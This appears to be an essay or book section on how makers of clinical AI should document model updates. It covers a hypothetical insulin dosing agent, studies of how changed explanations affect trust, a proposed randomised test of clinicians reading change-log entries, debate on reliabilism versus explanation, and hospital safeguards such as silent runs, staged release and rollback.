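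A log entry has to support both tasks. The maker can select cases where the versions disagree and give the full advice from both. "Now usually advises less insulin" describes only the difference, so it is useful only to a nurse who remembers the usual dose. The maker could add "for example, 6 units where it used to advise 8", which also helps a nurse who has never used the old version.

### When only the explanation changes

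Some updates change the reasons the software displays but not its advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated this effect in three experiments with 361, 394 and 412 online participants. Each person made 30 decisions with help from a model that displayed the two inputs that contributed most to its prediction. After 15 decisions, the researchers announced an update. Everyone in an experiment then got the same predictions, but the displayed inputs stayed the same for one group, changed partly for a second and almost completely for a third.

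In the first experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few of them knew much about. In the other two, they judged whether borrowers would repay loans, where most people have some idea of what matters. In one loan experiment, the model first cited facts that people consider irrelevant, such as the state where the borrower lived, and later cited sensible ones, such as income. In the other, the order was reversed.

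None of the experiments gave reliable evidence that a change in explanation affected how often people followed the model. But in the loan experiments, changing the explanations almost completely raised satisfaction by 0.38 standard deviations when the new ones were more sensible and lowered it by 0.39 when they were less sensible, compared with the group whose explanations stayed the same. Trust ratings moved in the same directions, but the changes were smaller and less certain. Neither change affected satisfaction with the mushroom model, presumably because people couldn't tell a sensible reason from a silly one.

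People who noticed a larger change in the explanations tended to believe the model had become more accurate. They had no basis for this, because the researchers never told them which answers were right and every group received the same predictions.

Doctors know far more about kidney disease than these participants knew about loans, so the effect could be stronger in doctors. An entry saying that the insulin agent "now gives more weight to kidney function" would probably please them whether or not the new doses were better. If the maker asks clinicians only whether they trust the updated system, it may learn mainly that the explanation matches what they already believed.

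### What studies with clinicians add

Almost all of this evidence comes from members of the public. Very few studies, if any, seem to have examined clinicians reading a change log or adapting to an updated system. Recent studies of clinicians using a single version of a system can still help in designing a test.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) includes a study of eye disease in which trainees who disagreed with the AI's first choice changed 75.4% of their decisions, while experts changed 42.6%. Trainees may therefore be more exposed to a harmful update, and experts may be slower to benefit from a good one. A test that doesn't report results for the two groups separately could hide both problems.

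Average results can also hide variation between people. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a study of 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks in which the effects of AI assistance varied widely between radiologists, and AI errors were a major cause of harm.

The clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) rated the tool's explanations as highly useful, but the study was too small to show whether the tool helped. Five senior clinicians were right 80% of the time with the tool and 56% without it, while three junior clinicians were right 60% of the time with it and 73% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

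Clinicians' behavior also changes as they use a system. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the share of visits in which the AI's first check raised its most serious alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. In a before-and-after comparison around an update, this kind of learning could look like an effect of the entry, so the test needs to compare two groups at the same time.

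Few trials allow for such learning. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how users adapt over time. The paper also shows that randomising individual cases, so that the same clinician gets help with some patients and not others, can bias the results, because what the clinician learns from the assisted cases carries over to the rest. Its framework assumes that nobody updates the algorithm during the trial.

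Carry-over would be worse in a test of a log entry, because a doctor who has read that kidney patients now get less insulin can't forget it for the next case. The hospital should therefore randomise clinicians to read either the entry or a bare notice.

### A test for the insulin agent

The hospital could run this test on simulated patients, so that no real patient receives a wrong dose. It would recruit prescribers who will use the agent and randomly assign them to the two groups, with a similar mix of trainees and specialists in each.

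Each clinician first doses 30 patients with advice from version 4.1 and learns after each one whether the advice was good. This run-in lets clinicians form habits, so that the test can show whether the entry corrects those habits. The clinicians then see six possible updates in random order, three beneficial and three harmful, and the agent returns to version 4.1 after each.

The maker creates the harmful versions on purpose. For example, one might raise the dose for patients who have stopped eating. A panel of diabetes specialists decides what range of doses is acceptable for each patient, without knowing which version produced which dose. An update counts as harmful if it makes dosing worse by a measure the panel sets in advance, which gives dangerous overdoses the most weight.

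The maker writes an entry for each version with its usual methods. The entry must leave out the panel's verdict, such as "harmful", because readers could otherwise repeat it without understanding the change. The other group sees only "The insulin dosing agent has a new version."

For each update, the clinicians then see eight patients, only some of whom have a changed dose under the new version. For the first four, they predict the new version's advice. For the other four, they see the advice and choose a dose themselves. Finally, they decide whether to keep the update or ask for version 4.1 back. This comes last because, on a real ward, people with a bare notice would also see the new doses and might notice a problem unaided.

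| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can they predict the new behaviour? | Share of predictions that match the new version's advice, compared with the best score the entry allows |
| Can they detect a harmful update? | Share of harmful updates they reject (the main result) |
| Do they become too suspicious? | Share of beneficial updates they reject |
| Do they rely on the advice when they should? | Share of acceptable doses they follow, and of unacceptable doses they change |
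| What does it cost them? | Reading time and time per patient |
| Do they like it? | Satisfaction, which the hospital records but doesn't use to pass the entry |

The hospital has to read the second and third rows together. Suppose the group with the bare notice rejects 45% of harmful updates and 20% of beneficial ones. If the group with the entry rejects 65% and 20%, the entry has helped people tell harmful updates from beneficial ones. If that group instead rejects 65% and 40%, the entry has mostly made people warier of updates in general, perhaps because they take any long notice as bad news.

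The real update can't be one of the six because nobody yet knows whether the lower dose for kidney patients is safer, so nobody can mark the decision right or wrong. The hospital can add the real update at the end, with prediction questions only. Afterwards, it should tell the clinicians which versions were invented, or they may follow false rules on the ward.

### How many clinicians the test needs

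The main result compares two proportions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements of harmful updates, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the two groups get right. Each clinician makes three such judgements, and these are not independent, because a cautious person will tend to reject all three. If ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements, the hospital has to multiply n by 1 + (3 − 1)ρ and then divide by three to get the number of clinicians. The table assumes ρ = 0.2.

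| Right with bare notice | Right with entry | Judgements per group if independent | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0% | 72.7% | 37 | 18 |
| 45% | 65% | 94 | 44 |
| 45% | 55% | 389 | 182 |

Relying on the first row would be risky because it uses the result of the grid experiment. That experiment compared two displays rather than an entry with a bare notice, and a written entry about insulin may well have a smaller effect than a picture of an agent walking into lava. The middle row is a more cautious guess and requires 88 clinicians, or about 98 recruits if a tenth drop out.

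The value of ρ is also a guess. If it were 0.5, the middle row would need 63 clinicians per group. A pilot with a dozen people would test the procedure and give a very rough estimate of ρ.

Even with 44 per group, the test would measure excessive suspicion only roughly. If both groups reject about a fifth of the beneficial updates, the margin of error on the difference between them would be around 11 percentage points. The comparison of trainees with specialists would be even less precise.

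Few hospitals have 98 prescribers to spare for one test, and none could repeat it for every release. Several hospitals could run it together once for each format of entry, and again if the maker changes the format substantially. For an ordinary release, the hospital can ask ten clinicians to read the draft and predict the advice for a few patients. Ten readers are too few to measure a benefit, but enough to find bad wording. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a sentence, the chance that at least one of the ten will is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Someone should ask anyone who misunderstands a sentence what they thought it meant, so that the maker can rewrite it before the notice reaches the ward.

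## Judging how far the log can be trusted, and what to use beside it

A nurse can fully understand the insulin notice and still give the wrong dose, because the notice may leave out the change that matters for that patient. Some critics of medical AI think more broadly that hospitals should demand proof that a system works instead of explanations. On that view, a maker should spend less on describing its updates and more on testing them.

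### Whether proven reliability is enough

Hatherley links this view to Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). For updates, it means doctors needn't know why April's advice differs from March's, as long as they know April's version is robust and reliable.

*Computational reliabilism* is a philosophical theory along these lines. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that people have good grounds to believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning its outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, through formal checks, performance tests and expert scrutiny. Durán's definition also covers maintenance, so the good record of version 4.1 of the insulin agent is not enough on its own to justify trusting version 4.2.

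High accuracy is not enough even on this theory. Durán discusses a neural network that sorted ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and was right about 95% of the time. When its developers retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was more than an accident of training. Durán still argues that the network's output gives no grounds for believing that someone is a criminal, because facial features alone can't support that belief. This seems right, but it brings back part of the problem, because somebody has to look for the reasons behind a scan-reading model's output to learn whether it relies on lung tissue or on the make of the scanner.

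The critics also argue that post hoc explanations mislead. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) set out this case before answering it in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They quote Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. They also cite experiments in which explanation tools gave reassuring accounts of untrained models, and in which people trusted explanations with no content about as much as real ones.

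Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that the explanation tool is itself opaque, so a doctor who sees a heat map has no better grounds for trusting the map than for trusting the model. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that readers tend to treat explanations as causal. They may then trust a model because it seems to confirm what they believe, or wrongly dismiss it because it doesn't.

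These criticisms apply to the explanations in a change log, such as "The new version gives more weight to kidney function", which the critics are right to distrust until someone has tested them. They don't apply to counts such as "The dose fell in 48 of 60 cases", because anyone with both versions and the cases can repeat the count.

### What imperfect explanations can still do

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists who worked with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays when the software showed which parts of the image had influenced it. These radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

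That result doesn't transfer easily to updates. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge it independently, but a doctor who reads that lactate now counts for more has nothing comparable to inspect. The explanations also covered only a single version. Hatherley and colleagues' more general point, that an approximation can help people predict what a model will do, is stronger, and the maker can test whether a log entry does this.

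Hatherley argues that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system can't question it, and that an update adds a second disagreement, between the new version and the old one. A tired doctor who isn't told why the system changed may defer to the newer version even when it is worse.

Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do for a patient. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor with a trustworthy result still has to deliberate before acting on it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to them, discusses this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. A patient who has fainted from low glucose before may prefer to accept slightly high readings, even if the recommended dose is right for most people.

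Hatherley suggests that models simple enough to inspect may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings until better methods exist. The maker can compare the branches of two small decision trees directly. Such models may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often, and a tree can grow too large to follow.

### An update that is better on average and worse for one group

The emergency admission model that Siddappa and colleagues studied is a good test of both positions. With laboratory results added, the model identified slightly more of the patients who were later admitted overall, but far fewer of those who had no results yet.

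If the hospital goes by overall reliability, it should adopt the new model, but Hatherley points out that the most reliable model can change depending on whether one measures reliability for a whole population, a local community or people with a particular disease. A defender of reliabilism can answer that a doctor with an untested patient should use the figure for untested patients. This is sensible until the groups become too small. An untested 85-year-old with chest pain belongs to at least three groups, and the hospital may have records of only six people who belong to all of them.

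*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to a related objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that some errors are too rare to affect a system's overall accuracy but so serious that users should stop regarding it as reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and sets out conditions for suspending or revising trust. In the admission example, the missing evidence was a separate result for untested patients. The hospital could stop using the list for them and keep using it for everyone else.

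Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the required level of reliability also depends on the stakes. A missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary alert. They also argue that reliability is a property of the user and the system together, since an experienced user may discount an output that a novice would accept. This gives reliabilists a reason to want a log. A doctor who knows that the new model rarely flags untested patients will make fewer mistakes than a doctor who uses the same model without knowing this.

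The explanations are less useful at first. "Age now counts for less" is true of the new model, but doctors would have learned nothing from it about patients without laboratory results. A better explanation would be that the model now relies on those results and has little to replace them when they are missing. This suggests another risk that nobody has measured, such as a day when the laboratory's computer fails and no patient has results. The maker should then test that case.

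The maker should therefore use the group results to decide whether to release the update, because it can check them directly. An explanation is most useful for choosing which groups to check next.

### What better writing cannot fix

A short description has to omit some behaviour. Suppose a log records only whether each of the insulin agent's 1,000 reference doses fell, rose or stayed the same. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 478 digits. A 40-word notice drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000 words can take at most 5,000⁴⁰ forms, a number with 148 digits, so most patterns can't have a distinct notice. Real updates are more orderly, but even the insulin notice leaves out 14 changes. The full list is exact but too long to read at the bedside.

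A reference set also can't show what happens to patients unlike those in it. Durán's example of a serious hidden error is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software included a module from Ariane 4 that converted a velocity into a 16-bit number. The module had worked on every earlier flight, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large to fit in 16 bits.

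The insulin agent could fail in a similar way. If the hospital starts using a new diabetes drug in June, a reference set from January will contain nobody who takes it. Adding another 10,000 patients from January wouldn't help. The maker can invent cases and compare the two versions' doses, but it has no patient outcomes to show which dose is safer.

Even for patients in the set, several explanations can fit the same change. Suppose the insulin agent also receives haemoglobin levels, and all 48 patients whose dose fell have both poor kidney function and anaemia, which often occur together. "Less insulin for poor kidney function" and "less insulin for anaemia" describe those 48 reductions equally well, but they give different predictions for an anaemic patient with healthy kidneys. The maker can run such patients through both versions, which may rule out one explanation, but other inputs may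 also vary with kidney function. The retraining test doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing the kidney ward's records removes both conditions at once.

Sometimes no medical term fits what the model has learned. Durán mentions the well-known example of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which was the wrong feature but an easy one to name. A lung-scan model might instead respond to a faint variation in brightness that depends partly on scar tissue and partly on how the scanner sharpened the image. If the maker calls this "fine scarring", radiologists will take the term in its usual sense and expect the wrong patients to be affected. A heat map wouldn't help much because, as Ankolekar notes, it shows which regions the algorithm weighted most but not what it detected in them. The maker can do better by showing the scans whose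 results changed and saying that it has no name for what they share.

### Who checks the maker

A maker may also withhold some of what it knows. Durán and Jongsma mention deliberate corporate secrecy as one source of opacity. There can be good reasons for secrecy. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* points out that sharing code or data may reveal trade secrets or sensitive personal information. But if an entry attributes a change only to "data from a partner hospital", a doctor can't judge whether that hospital's patients resemble their own. The maker could describe those patients without naming the hospital. It could also let customers run the old and new versions on their own cases without revealing the parameters.

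The maker also chooses the tests for its own update. Durán notes that developers can produce high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings. The choice of groups can also make an update look better than it is. If the insulin agent's maker divided its results by age alone, it might find no group above its 10% limit and send no notice. To prevent this, an outside body could choose the groups and keep a set of test cases that the maker never sees.

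Most doctors can't do this checking themselves. Schmidt and Blatt argue that users and the public depend mainly on certification, which requires institutions able to provide it. But Ferrario and Hatherley point out that under the EU AI Act, many updates need no new assessment, including some that change how well a system works for a subgroup.

Checking every entry would be a large task. If each of the 1,614 devices on FDA's list had one update a quarter, the agency would receive about 6,450 entries a year, or 26 every working day. It could inspect a random sample instead. With a 5% sample, a maker that wrote four misleading entries a year would have a 19% chance of having at least one inspected (1 − 0.95⁴). That chance may be enough to deter a maker if the penalty is serious, but sampling would leave most misleading entries uncorrected.

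### Safeguards that do not depend on an explanation

Hospitals can protect patients from some bad updates without knowing why the advice changed.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it prevents or catches that a log may not | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the model | Accuracy may fall as patients and practice change | Prevents new errors from retraining | Drift and changes in other equipment |
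| Training for compatibility | Some of the possible improvement | Prevents many new errors, even ones nobody could describe | Losses in small groups |
| Running the new version silently | A second system, staff time and delay | Faults in live data; patients missing from the reference set | How staff respond to the advice |
| Staged release | Two versions in use at once | Misunderstandings in real work | Rare harms, and patients the first ward doesn't treat |
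| Rollback | Keeping the old version ready to run | Limits how long any harm continues | Harm nobody has noticed |
| Outcome monitoring | Many patients and a long wait | Harm from causes nobody predicted | Small or slow effects |

Locking gives doctors the most stable system, but it doesn't guarantee stable results. The mammography tool flagged far more examinations after an upgrade to the X-ray equipment, even though the tool itself had not changed. Locking is more useful for a limited period, for example while the hospital tests a new version.

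Compatibility training needs known right answers, and it can make results worse for a small group. If the old version was right for 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one gets five of those 900 wrong, the compatibility score is 99.4%, even if those five are every dialysis patient in the set. The maker can give such patients extra weight in training, but only if it has identified them. Limiting how many actions a new treatment policy may change has the same weakness.

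When a hospital runs a new version silently, that version processes live patients but staff see only the old version's advice. A silent run would have exposed the problem with the admission model, because counting the two versions' alerts side by side would have revealed the loss of alerts for untested patients. The lost alerts came to about half a percent of visits, or roughly one a day in a department with 200 daily visits. Staff using only the new list would have had no reason to notice the missing alerts.

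The silent run has to last long enough to include patients from uncommon groups. If a group makes up one in 500 patients, the hospital needs about 1,500 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from that group. For a treatment policy, even a long silent run leaves out the patient states that would arise only if clinicians followed the new version's advice.

Staged release fills part of that gap because staff on one ward act on the new advice. The insulin agent's first ward should include patients with kidney disease, or the trial will miss the group whose doses changed most. But if the update causes one serious harm per 200 patients, a trial on 100 patients has a 61% chance of showing none. The hospital can't count on experienced staff to catch bad advice either. Ankolekar cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions biased radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong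 diagnosis, whatever their experience.

Hatherley and colleagues recommend that hospitals introduce AI in a way they can reverse. However, going back to an earlier version isn't always safe. If the maker retrained a stroke tool because the hospital had upgraded its scanners, the old version may read the new scans badly. Staff who have adapted to the new version would also have to relearn which errors the old one makes.

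Somebody also has to decide when to restore the old version. Suppose 5% of the kidney group had dangerously low glucose under the old insulin doses, and the first ward treats 40 such patients in a month. The hospital might restore the old version if six or more of them have dangerously low glucose. If the true rate is still 5%, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But if the update has doubled the rate to 10%, six or more patients would be affected only 21% of the time, so a first month below that threshold would be weak evidence that the update is safe.

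Detecting a doubling reliably takes many more patients. The hospital would need about 432 patients in the kidney group on each version, by the formula used for the test of clinicians. If that group makes up 6% of patients, each version would need about 7,200 patients in total. Several hospitals could pool their results, although each would still need its own checks. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) calls for every site to repeat validation regularly, and notes that researchers rarely study how useful models are after deployment.

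Outcome figures also need a comparison group. If glucose control improves after an update, the cause may be a new ward protocol. Giving wards the new version at randomly chosen times and comparing their results would separate the update's effect from that of most other changes. The hospital can count low glucose readings within hours of each dose the insulin agent sets, but it may have to wait years to see whether a drug prevents second strokes.
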